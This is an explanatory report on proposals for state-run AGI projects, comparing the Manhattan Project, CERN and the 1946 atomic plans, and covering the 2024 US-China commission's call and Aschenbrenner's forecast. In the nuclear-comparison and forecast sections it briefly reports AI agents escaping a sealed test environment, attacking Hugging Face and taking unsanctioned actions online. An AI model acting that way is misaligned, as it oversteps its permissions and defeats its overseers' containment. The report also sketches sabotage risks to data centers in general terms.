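# Government-led AGI projects: proposals to win the race and proposals to control the technology

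## What a government-led AGI project would be, and the precedents behind the idea

In a government-led AGI project, one state, or several working together, would take charge of building artificial general intelligence instead of leaving the work to competing companies. Since 2023, such proposals have come both from people who want their country to build AGI first and from people who want to slow its development and keep it under control. Both groups cite the same few precedents, especially the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

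In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Levin and Maas (2020) used a stricter definition in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, requiring at least human-level ability in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Levin and Maas gave two reasons for treating AGI and superintelligence as closely related. A machine with human-level understanding would still have a computer's speed and memory, so it would outdo people in many areas from the start, and it might then repeatedly improve its own design. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and a frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models of its time.

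Today's frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are private companies that grew with very little government oversight. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that this sets AI apart from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications.

### Degrees of state involvement

People often call a change in that arrangement "nationalization". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies, because governments can take control by degrees.

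In the mildest form, a government contracts to buy from frontier developers and gives them priority access to scarce supplies such as chips and electricity, while the companies keep their owners and their plans. However, the Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, may allow the president to force companies to accept contracts for the national defense. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that a president who used the law to pull AGI development into one project could get much the same result as nationalization without nationalizing any company.

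In a public-private consortium, government and companies run one project together and the companies keep a commercial stake. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between US companies, the US government and its allies. It argues that the companies have the expertise, and that letting them profit is the best way for a government to get their active help rather than grudging compliance.

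Nationalization in the strict sense means that the state owns the project. The state can take over existing companies or found a project of its own, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as separate options. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March 2026 that "it might be better" if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current course. Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), wants the state to step in only if the companies fail financially, and to turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. His motive is public benefit and has little to do with a race.

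A joint laboratory is one that several states found, fund and govern. Some advocates also want to ban the most advanced work everywhere else in the world, which would give the laboratory a monopoly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that even a short monopoly would have several benefits. The project could slow down at the most dangerous stage, when the ability to pause for a few months at a time might matter a great deal. It could forbid particularly dangerous uses. It could also more easily guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

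The ban changes the institution more than the extra member states do, because it has to bind people who never joined, whereas a laboratory needs only its members' consent. The same problem can also arise for a national project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a successful US project would probably have to absorb friendly projects and block those of adversaries.

### Winning and controlling

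Any of these arrangements can serve either of two aims. Race advocates want a government project so that their country reaches AGI before a rival. They care about the lead, meaning the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. Safety advocates want a government project to prevent misuse, a reckless race, or loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down a system that acts against their intentions.

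Many people hold both aims. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues for an allied partnership on both grounds: the allies together would have a clear lead in chips and talent, and their project would be safer and less likely to provoke conflict than one the United States ran alone. But the aims conflict over how to use a lead. A race advocate would extend it, while a safety advocate would use it to test and delay, and may prefer an arrangement in which no country has a lead. Forethought lists among its aims that no single country should end up in control of superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with a project whose purpose is national victory.

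### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. President Franklin Roosevelt tentatively approved it in January 1942, after scientists had warned that Germany might be working on such a weapon, and the Army Corps of Engineers took over management. The Corps built a design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Since nobody could be sure which production method would work, it also built plants for two different bomb fuels, uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. At its peak the program employed well over 100,000 people. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and used the weapon against Japan in August.

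The program cost an estimated $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The first estimate, which covered costs only to 1944, was about $148 million. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department unlimited funding, though they knew almost nothing about the work. The project ended in 1946, when a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took charge of the country's atomic activities.

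Race advocates want to copy the urgency, money and single chain of command of past government projects, but they tend to leave out who the customer was. The Congressional Research Service compared the bomb project and the Apollo moon program with the federal energy research of the 1970s, which most observers count as less successful, and found two differences that money could not make up for. The bomb and moon projects each had a single, concrete goal and the government as their customer, while energy researchers had several, sometimes conflicting goals and had to produce something private buyers would want. AGI falls awkwardly between the two cases. It has no agreed finish line like a detonation, and frontier developers already sell their models to the public. A government that took over such a business would have to decide whether to keep serving its customers, a decision that General Leslie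 Groves never faced as manager of the bomb project.

### CERN

CERN is the precedent for cooperation. Representatives of twelve European states approved its founding convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, and it came into force on 29 September 1954. The Dutch government's treaty record on Overheid.nl (1953) lists Britain, France, West Germany and Yugoslavia among the twelve. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN does "pure scientific and fundamental" research, has no concern with military work, and must publish its results or make them generally available.

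The text, as amended in 1971, is just as specific about power and money. Each member state has one vote in the governing council. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, the budget and new programs need a two-thirds majority, and admitting a new state needs a unanimous vote. Members pay in proportion to their average national income over three years, though the council may cap any one state's share. The staff, which numbers in the low thousands, may not take instructions from any government. A member may withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security, and it may leave the organization.

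CERN's costs are much lower than those of the bomb project. According to Levin and Maas, its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, took about ten years to build at an average of about $475 million a year, with full operating costs of more than $1 billion a year.

In an informal online history, Seifert traces CERN from a proposal that a French official read out in December 1949, through a UNESCO resolution that the American physicist Isidor Rabi put forward in June 1950, to its final ratification. He argues that the United States backed the plan partly to tie West Germany into Europe and partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons there, since the laboratory would have no test reactors. Seifert calls the piece "~propaganda" and a patchwork of inferences, so his account of the motives is best treated as conjecture. Even though the laboratory had no military purpose, it took about four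 and a half years to get from the first proposal to full ratification.

Advocates of a joint AI laboratory borrow CERN's pooled budget and shared vote, though several of them use the CERN name for quite different institutions. Where the purpose is to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, they have to drop CERN's duty to publish, because a laboratory cannot guard its model weights and also make its results generally available. CERN also never had a monopoly. Under its convention, it is meant to cooperate with national laboratories and avoid duplicating their work, and its members are free to keep running them.

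### The atomic plans of 1946

The precedent for a monopoly comes from two American plans that never took effect. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, released a report by a board of consultants under David Lilienthal. The board proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run the plants that could produce bomb material, while nations could pursue harmless uses under license.

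Their reasoning was based on the weakness of inspection. If nations run dangerous plants themselves and promise to use them peacefully, inspectors must work out what each operator intends. Inspectors have a simpler task if only the international body may run such plants, because they only have to look for plants that don't belong to it, and finding one is enough to raise the alarm. The same reasoning underlies proposals for a joint AI laboratory with a ban on all others.

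Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as US delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no great power should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto. The negotiations failed, and the authority was never created.

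Safety advocates borrow the idea of international ownership, rather than inspection alone, from the 1946 US plan for controlling atomic energy. They talk less about the order of steps, the issue over which the plan failed. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, asked other countries to accept controls before it disarmed. A country with a lead in AI would be in a similar position toward any state it invited into a joint laboratory.

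### The price of a crash program, as it looked in 2020

Levin and Maas wrote *Roadmap to a Roadmap* when the most startling recent advance was GPT-3, a language model that took an estimated $12 million in compute to train. The paper is dated, but it gives the clearest estimate of what a crash program would cost. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product in their peak years. In 2020, that share was about $80 billion a year, roughly 170 times the average yearly cost of building the Large Hadron Collider.

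Levin and Maas also argued that when such a sum would help depends on a problem's "surface area", meaning how readily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, since nobody yet knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into parts such as isotope separation and metallurgy, so more money could speed up the work. Levin and Maas called the corresponding stage in AI the "runway" and thought the field had most likely not reached it.

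A government can misjudge whether AGI is within reach. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative in pursuit of something like AGI, long before the science was ready. Levin and Maas worried more about what happens once officials in one country believe that money can buy AGI within a few years. Those officials will assume that a rival has reached the same conclusion, and each side then has reason to start at once, even if neither wants the technology for conquest.

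Their assumption that private companies could not afford a sprint of this size, ten to a hundred times larger than the AI projects of 2020, now looks outdated. They noted that no AI laboratory had secured even a multibillion-dollar annual budget. In the first nine months of 2025, however, AI-related spending accounted for around 38% of real US economic growth, according to a St. Louis Fed analysis that Futurism cites and that some economists dispute. Advocates of a government project can no longer argue that nobody else could pay for it, so they have to rest their case on direction, security or control.

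### The case against the nuclear comparison

The nuclear comparison appears in research as well as politics. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw on it. A US congressional commission on China gave it official standing in 2024 by recommending a program modelled on the Manhattan Project. In the autumn of 2026, several writers argued against the comparison.

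The most common objection to the Manhattan Project comparison is that the US government initiated and oversaw the bomb project from beginning to end, while AGI development is under private control. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (2026) treats the two efforts as opposites for that reason alone. The description is accurate, but it is weaker as an argument against a government project, because private control is what advocates of such a project want to change.

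In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that may harm millions of people. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company heads answer to investors. Gibbons proposes oversight and regulation for everyone involved. A national project would move the decision to release a model to an elected government, but one person could still end up making it.

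Gibbons argues that the comparison fails because "surety", the Pentagon's term for the assurance that weapons are safe, secure and under control, is much easier to achieve for warheads than for AI. Armies lock warheads away, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely as they can. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for an assigned task. A government laboratory could operate without selling its models, but it would still have to keep its agents contained.

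The 1946 plans pose another difficulty for safety advocates. Nuclear material is far easier for inspectors to track and count than the components of AI, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article summarized in Russian in Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The problem with the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI"). The article also objects that the comparison overstates the success of the nuclear system, which is still debated.

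In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) suspects that people find the nuclear analogy comforting because they know that governments managed that race and the world survived. In his *Financial Times* column, published in Arabic by the newspaper Al Bayan as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), he argues that the real difference is in political economy. The bomb came out of state-funded science, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising, funded first by technology companies' cash reserves and now increasingly by Wall Street. Tooze grants that private contractors also profited from the nuclear arms race, but the state directed the work. He adds a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A government that took over AI development to slow it down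 would face that risk.

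## The 2024 US-China commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) gave the Manhattan Project comparison official standing. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security, report every year, and recommend new laws or administrative action. It cannot fund its proposals or give orders to agencies, and Congress can ignore its advice, though some of its recommendations become law. According to the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), Congress passed an act in 2018 that adopted many of the commission's 2017 proposals on screening foreign investment.

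Others in Washington had already used the Manhattan Project's name for AI that year. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, had drafted an executive order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. They also wanted an immediate review of burdensome regulations, and industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. Four months later the commission asked for a program aimed at AGI itself rather than a series of military projects.

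### The recommendation

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024, makes 32 recommendations and marks ten as the most important. The first of the ten asks Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" with the aim of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

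The commission's definition of AGI sets two thresholds. A system must at least equal people in every cognitive domain, and it must also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equalled people in every domain would meet the first threshold but not the second, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

The commission proposed giving the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies "and others", with funding to match. Congress usually provides money for one year at a time, but a company building a data center wants to know that its customer will still be paying when the building opens. The commission also proposed that the secretary of defense assign a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem so that the project would have national priority.

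### How a DX rating works

The Defense Priorities and Allocations System lets the US government move its orders to the front of a company's queue. The Commerce Department administers it under the Defense Production Act. Orders carry one of two ratings, DO or DX. A company must put DO-rated orders ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and DX-rated orders ahead of both. The Pentagon reserves DX for the few programs its leaders judge most urgent. In 2007, for example, Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave the rating to the mine-resistant trucks that American troops needed in Iraq.

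Suppose a manufacturer has promised 1,000 AI servers to a bank and another 1,000 to the Air Force under a DO rating, all for delivery in March, and can build only 2,000 by then. The AGI program then places a DX-rated order for 1,000 more, also for March. The manufacturer must normally accept the order and build those servers first, then the Air Force's, while the bank waits. It must also pass the DX rating on when it orders chips and memory for these servers, so its suppliers prioritize their own orders in the same way. The manufacturer may not charge the government more than it charges other customers for comparable orders.

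A DX rating determines who gets scarce goods first, but it does not increase the supply. It also binds only companies that US law can reach. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the American company Nvidia designs many of them. A DX rating could therefore give the program priority at Nvidia, but it would not give the US government any power over the factories in Taiwan.

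The commission's phrase "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" also covers a much broader category than a type of truck. Priority is useful because few orders have it. If every chip and transformer bound for an AI company qualified, the companies would still compete with one another for the same supplies, and weapons programs with the lower rating would wait behind them.

### What the commission left open

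Despite its name, the program looks most like the mildest form of state involvement, government contracts with private companies. The commissioners did not propose a laboratory, a director, or even a rough budget. They referred to leading companies in the plural, so Congress could follow the advice fully without centralizing development.

The commission gave more detail in other recommendations. In its fourth, on export controls, it listed the departments that should sit on a new task force, said who should oversee it, and proposed giving officials 30 days to tell Congress about certain export licenses. A year later, the commission called for a government-owned, contractor-run drone factory that would prioritize systems troops could have within 12 to 24 months.

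The AGI recommendation includes no safety condition. It does not require a system to pass a test before the program builds a more powerful one, set a security standard for model weights, or include a plan for keeping people in control. It also has no rule for stopping, and because its definition of AGI has two thresholds, it is unclear when the United States would have "acquired" AGI. Allies have no role in the program, even though the report's introduction calls for a US-led coalition on trade and investment policy.

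As an advisory body, the commission could reasonably leave the budget and the organization chart to Congress. Its omission of a safety condition and a stopping rule is harder to excuse, because those two would determine what the country did with a lead.

### How the commissioners explained it

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also a senior adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, explained the proposal to Reuters by saying that "China is racing towards AGI." He argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategy. Helberg gave the example of faster permits for data centers, since a shortage of energy infrastructure was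 holding back the training of large models. The commission's two instruments would do little about that. A DX rating, for example, gives an order priority with suppliers but does not speed up permits.

Two other commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, gave a fuller account to Axios in February 2025. Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. In the Manhattan Project, private companies ran the plants that made the bomb fuel, but the government owned the plants, decided what they made and took everything they produced. The commission proposed contracts with companies but did not ask for government ownership or control.

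Axios asked the two men about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that most people would rather the US government have this capability than the Chinese government. He acknowledged that there were risks along the way and said the country would have to confront them. But his preference doesn't address the danger Axios raised, because it matters much less which government paid for a system if nobody can correct it or shut it down.

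Schriver was not troubled that the new administration was pulling back from regulation. He did not think officials were "completely allergic" to rules in this field, and complacency while China surged ahead would have worried him more. Both commissioners treated safety as something to work out during the race rather than a condition for entering it.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Critics attacked Helberg's claim as soon as the report came out. In its nearly 800 pages they found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending the American program and none with evidence that China was trying to get there first. They compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. They also listed technical errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These errors suggest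 that no specialist read the draft closely, but they have no bearing on what China is doing. The lack of evidence is more serious, though the commissioners had also received classified briefings that year and may have known more than they could publish.

A later research paper by the commission's own staff, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), strengthened the critics' case. It distinguishes AGI from what Chinese officials call "general AI". Translators often render the Chinese term as "artificial general intelligence", but Chinese documents use it for broadly capable AI, without human intelligence as the standard. Its aims are economic, such as higher productivity in manufacturing and models fitted to particular industries. In August 2025 China's State Council made widespread adoption the organizing principle of its AI policy. In Luong's reading, Beijing expects to win through ubiquitous use and steady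 improvement rather than a single breakthrough model.

Luong leaves open whether China emphasizes adoption by preference or because it lacks advanced chips. If the shortage is the reason, China might change course once it has enough chips.

Other officials and analysts in Washington describe China as a determined rival, but not one racing to AGI. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that Beijing deliberately backs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Mahmood (2026) testified to a House committee for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. His testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, calls China a "fast-following adversary" that wants to overtake the United States by 2030 but lacks the capital, talent and chips to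 do it.

The House committee and Mahmood agree that much Chinese progress depends on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. Mahmood cited Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. He also treated the steady gap between Chinese and American models as a sign of copying, since independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. That inference is weak, because a lasting chip shortage could also produce a steady lag, and Luong credits Chinese laboratories with popularizing methods that the leading American developers now use. But if Mahmood is even partly right, an American crash program would give China better models to copy, unless the program guarded them much more closely than the companies do.

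Kuiken's answer to the critics does not depend on proof that China is racing to build AGI. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. Two months after the commission's report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American models despite US controls on chip exports.

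Official plans also don't fully show what Chinese companies want. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", according to the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. A company that stays close behind the leader could reach AGI soon after the leader does, whatever Beijing's official goal is.

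The strength of this answer depends on the size of the American lead, which most recent estimates put at about half a year. The Hindustan Times gives around six months, and Mahmood gave about seven in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model GLM 5.3.

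That lead is small given how much more American companies spend. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion in AI-related capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion by China's major cloud providers. Another estimate put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. Luong's figures also imply that the American model with the most training compute that year used about 33 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

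Late in 2026 the American lead seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware reported that it could reach nine months, partly because American companies had made distillation harder and Washington had tightened its chip controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute through remote access to chips in other countries and another fifth from smuggled chips. *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November to block remote access. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has since admitted that its model training will slow. The nine-month lead is still only a forecast, however, since the largest Chinese companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips and others may find new places to rent computing power.

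Kuiken's argument is therefore a stronger case for acting quickly than for his program. The bomb project took three and a half years to reach its first test, so a new federal effort at the same speed would take several times as long as the lead it was meant to protect. It might also prompt China to start the race that Helberg described. Chip controls act faster, and the commission also asked Congress to strengthen them in the same 2024 list of recommendations.

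### The recommendations of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the commission's public recommendations no longer included the AGI program. The first of its 28 recommendations that year was to create a single body to enforce export controls and sanctions, work that several departments now divide among themselves. Commissioner Leland Miller explained in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) that the agencies had set their own priorities and operated separately, and that the government needed to stop treating these controls as an extra in trade negotiations. The commission also proposed that customers in China rent access to AI chips above a set threshold through the cloud instead of buying them. Suppliers would have to verify customers' identities and report suspicious activity.

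The commission kept the idea of a national technology drive but applied it to quantum computing. It asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, with three target fields (cryptography, drug discovery and materials science) and a new software institute. The proposed AGI program had no date or institution. The commissioners were also more open about the limits of their evidence, stating that, for the purposes of the recommendation, they presumed China was racing to build quantum computers that could break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had reasoned about AGI in much the same way, but Helberg had described a Chinese race to Reuters as established fact.

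One of the 28 recommendations, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified, so the commission may have secretly kept or revised its proposal for an AGI program. The public list omits the proposal without explanation. In the same month, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science, by executive order, without the act of Congress that the commission had wanted.

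AI took up more of the next report, mainly in connection with Chinese products, chips and data. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on how China turns data into an economic and military asset and another on the country's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights. By then Schriver chaired the commission and Kuiken was vice chair.

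Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary (2026) reports 30 recommendations, ten of them key. The commission wants independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations for sensitive uses of Chinese open-weight models, such as in critical infrastructure. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI program. It does not cover every recommendation, so the proposal may still be there, but it would be odd for the summary to omit a repeat of the leading proposal of 2024.

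Kuiken later moved on to another priority. According to Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site hostile to the commission, he told Reuters in August 2026 that the commission's most important recommendation was for Congress to create a national data strategy. He argued that over the previous five years China had learned to combine, label and refine its data and to get it quickly to the organizations that needed it.

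## A national project meant to buy time for safety

The commission asked for a program to reach AGI first and attached no safety condition. Other supporters of a US project want to be first because a country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. If the United States were a year ahead of China, its project could stop for six months to test a system that nobody understood and still finish first. Without a lead, it would have to choose between stopping and winning. In theory, using a lead this way lets one project serve both race advocates and safety advocates.

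### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wide audience with a 165-page series of essays, released on 4 June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him that April, after he had raised concerns about its security, according to a course page from Aalborg University. As Lawfare noted, at the time of the essays' release he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same ideas, and the fund has since grown to more than $1.5 billion. He therefore benefits financially if people believe that AI will advance quickly, though it is less clear that his investors would gain from a government takeover of the field.

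Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He wrote that OpenAI's models had gone from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in four years. BMann Consulting's *Article*, which reprints his chapter summaries, gives the trends behind the forecast. Compute was growing about threefold (half an order of magnitude) a year, and better algorithms were adding a similar gain, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year. He expected AGI to take over AI research and produce vastly superhuman systems about a year later, an acceleration he calls the intelligence explosion.

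*Situational Awareness* predicts in its chapter on government, "IV. The Project", that the United States will have some form of national AGI project under way between late 2026 and 2028. Its model is the American response to Covid in 2020. In late February few officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. The atomic bomb followed a similar course over a longer period. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee on uranium, which made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait months for $6,000. The committee also ignored a British report of March 1941 that called a bomb inevitable, and the full effort began only that December.

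Aschenbrenner expects officials to be just as slow about AI until most leading scientists agree that AGI is close and something frightens officials in Washington, such as an AI system that helps a novice make a biological weapon or one that hacks critical systems on its own. By then, he thinks, no president will leave the technology to a start-up.

Aschenbrenner thinks the government is more likely to form a joint venture with the AI developers and large cloud companies than to own them, with a relationship like the one the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. That overstates the change in ownership, but a company that "voluntarily" merged into a defense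 project would lose most of the freedom that ownership normally brings.

The core research team, a few hundred people, would move to a secure site and work in rooms built for classified information. They would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. The government would also guard the data centers. Most other employees and the civilian uses of the technology could stay in the private sector, or return to it once the most dangerous period was over. He compares this with Boeing, which built bombers for the Air Force and then used the same technology in its first passenger jet.

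### His argument for the project

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive": a national project will happen, whether or not anyone likes it. But in the same chapter he calls the project the only sane option and says an early start would be better than a late one. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* accurately says that he "both calls for and expects" it. His forecast depends on how officials behave when they are afraid, while his case for the project depends on whether a government would handle superintelligence better than companies would. He admits he isn't confident that a government would be competent.

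He thinks security alone justifies the project. If China made stealing model weights its top intelligence priority, he argues, no private company could stop it, and a developer's safety precautions would be worthless because the thief would be running the same system without them. He also wants an elected government with courts and a tested chain of command, not a chief executive, to control what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world.

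His third reason is that a merged project could decide to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, whereas competing companies would have to agree among themselves before any of them could wait without falling behind. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, argues that every month of lead matters for safety and that the greatest danger is a tight race in which both sides drop all caution. He believes the extra time would be useful because, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he considers the alignment of superhuman systems (getting them to act as people intend) a hard technical problem but probably a solvable one. A one-year lead would make little difference if the problem took twenty years to solve.

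Aschenbrenner grants that regulation might be appropriate if AI develops slowly, but he rejects it because he expects a single year in which the situation changes every week and officials must make decisions on ambiguous evidence. He compares this to fighting a war. A reader who expects the transition to take a decade can share most of his worries and still prefer a regulator.

### What he offers other countries

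The first of two offers Aschenbrenner proposes would let close allies join the project itself. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. He wants to include Britain for the AI company DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and the NATO countries for their industry. He also expects the allies to act as a check on how the United States uses the technology.

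A wider group of countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military value. China would have to accept second place permanently in exchange for a promise from the country that had just won the race. The Soviet Union refused the same order of steps in 1946. He expects the United States to enforce the ban on other projects if consent is not enough.

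### The forecast by the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical predictions have held up fairly well. He expected models to beat people with doctorates in raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, already outperformed such experts on advanced science questions. He expected developers to train models on computing clusters worth more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028. The New Atlantis puts the yearly investment committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program, at about that sum, but this doesn't show that a cluster of that size has been built.

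His predictions about politics are harder to judge. He thought Washington would start asking whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI in about 2026 or 2027. The US-China commission asked for one sooner, five months after his essays appeared. The alarming demonstrations he predicted have also happened. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither episode led the companies to merge, and they were still private and competing in December 2026.

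Two other triggers he described have occurred only partly or not at all. He thought China would likely have launched a formidable AGI effort by this stage, but the commission's researcher found that Chinese policy centered on widespread adoption. He also thought the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories might set off the project. Washington has instead been arguing about distillation, which does not require spies. The period he gave for the project's start began only in late 2026 and runs until 2028, so it is too early to call his central forecast wrong.

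### How Gladstone AI investigated a project

Aschenbrenner left open how such a project would work, and Gladstone AI, a firm with four employees, tried to find out. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* reports that the State Department had commissioned an earlier study of AI risk from the firm in 2022, and that the firm interviewed more than 200 people for it. During a laboratory tour for that study, a researcher took one of the firm's founders aside and asked the firm to recommend nationalization, which it did not do at the time.

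*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) presents what the two founders learned in another twelve months of work. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, people who had carried out cyberattacks for governments, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data center with a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals and asked how an enemy would attack it.

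Almost all of Harris and Harris's witnesses are anonymous, and black bars cover many technical passages, so outsiders can check little of the evidence. The findings about buildings are better supported, because they come from people who inspected a real site and from its head of security. The claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company relies mainly on the judgment of former officials, who may well be right but offer no public proof. Harris and Harris argue that company leaders underestimate the threat of espionage, but they also report the dissent of a former OpenAI researcher, who told them that the leaders fully understand the threat but would rather not fall behind.

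### The security failures they found

An enemy could stop an American project cheaply. One of the former soldiers described a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that would destroy a component the whole data center needed. The site was worth about $2 billion, and its head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. A fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but nobody had made it, because security rules for data centers come mostly from contracts with customers rather than from an assessment of what a hostile state could do.

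The equipment inside data centers is a second weakness. American data centers depend on transformers, generators and cables from China, which could hide means of sabotage in them or deliver them late. Harris and Harris also single out the small controller chip on each server board that monitors temperature and power. It keeps running when the server is off, and an attacker who controls it gains privileged access to the rest of the machine. One company in Taiwan makes about 70% of these chips. Moving such supply chains to the United States or its allies would take years.

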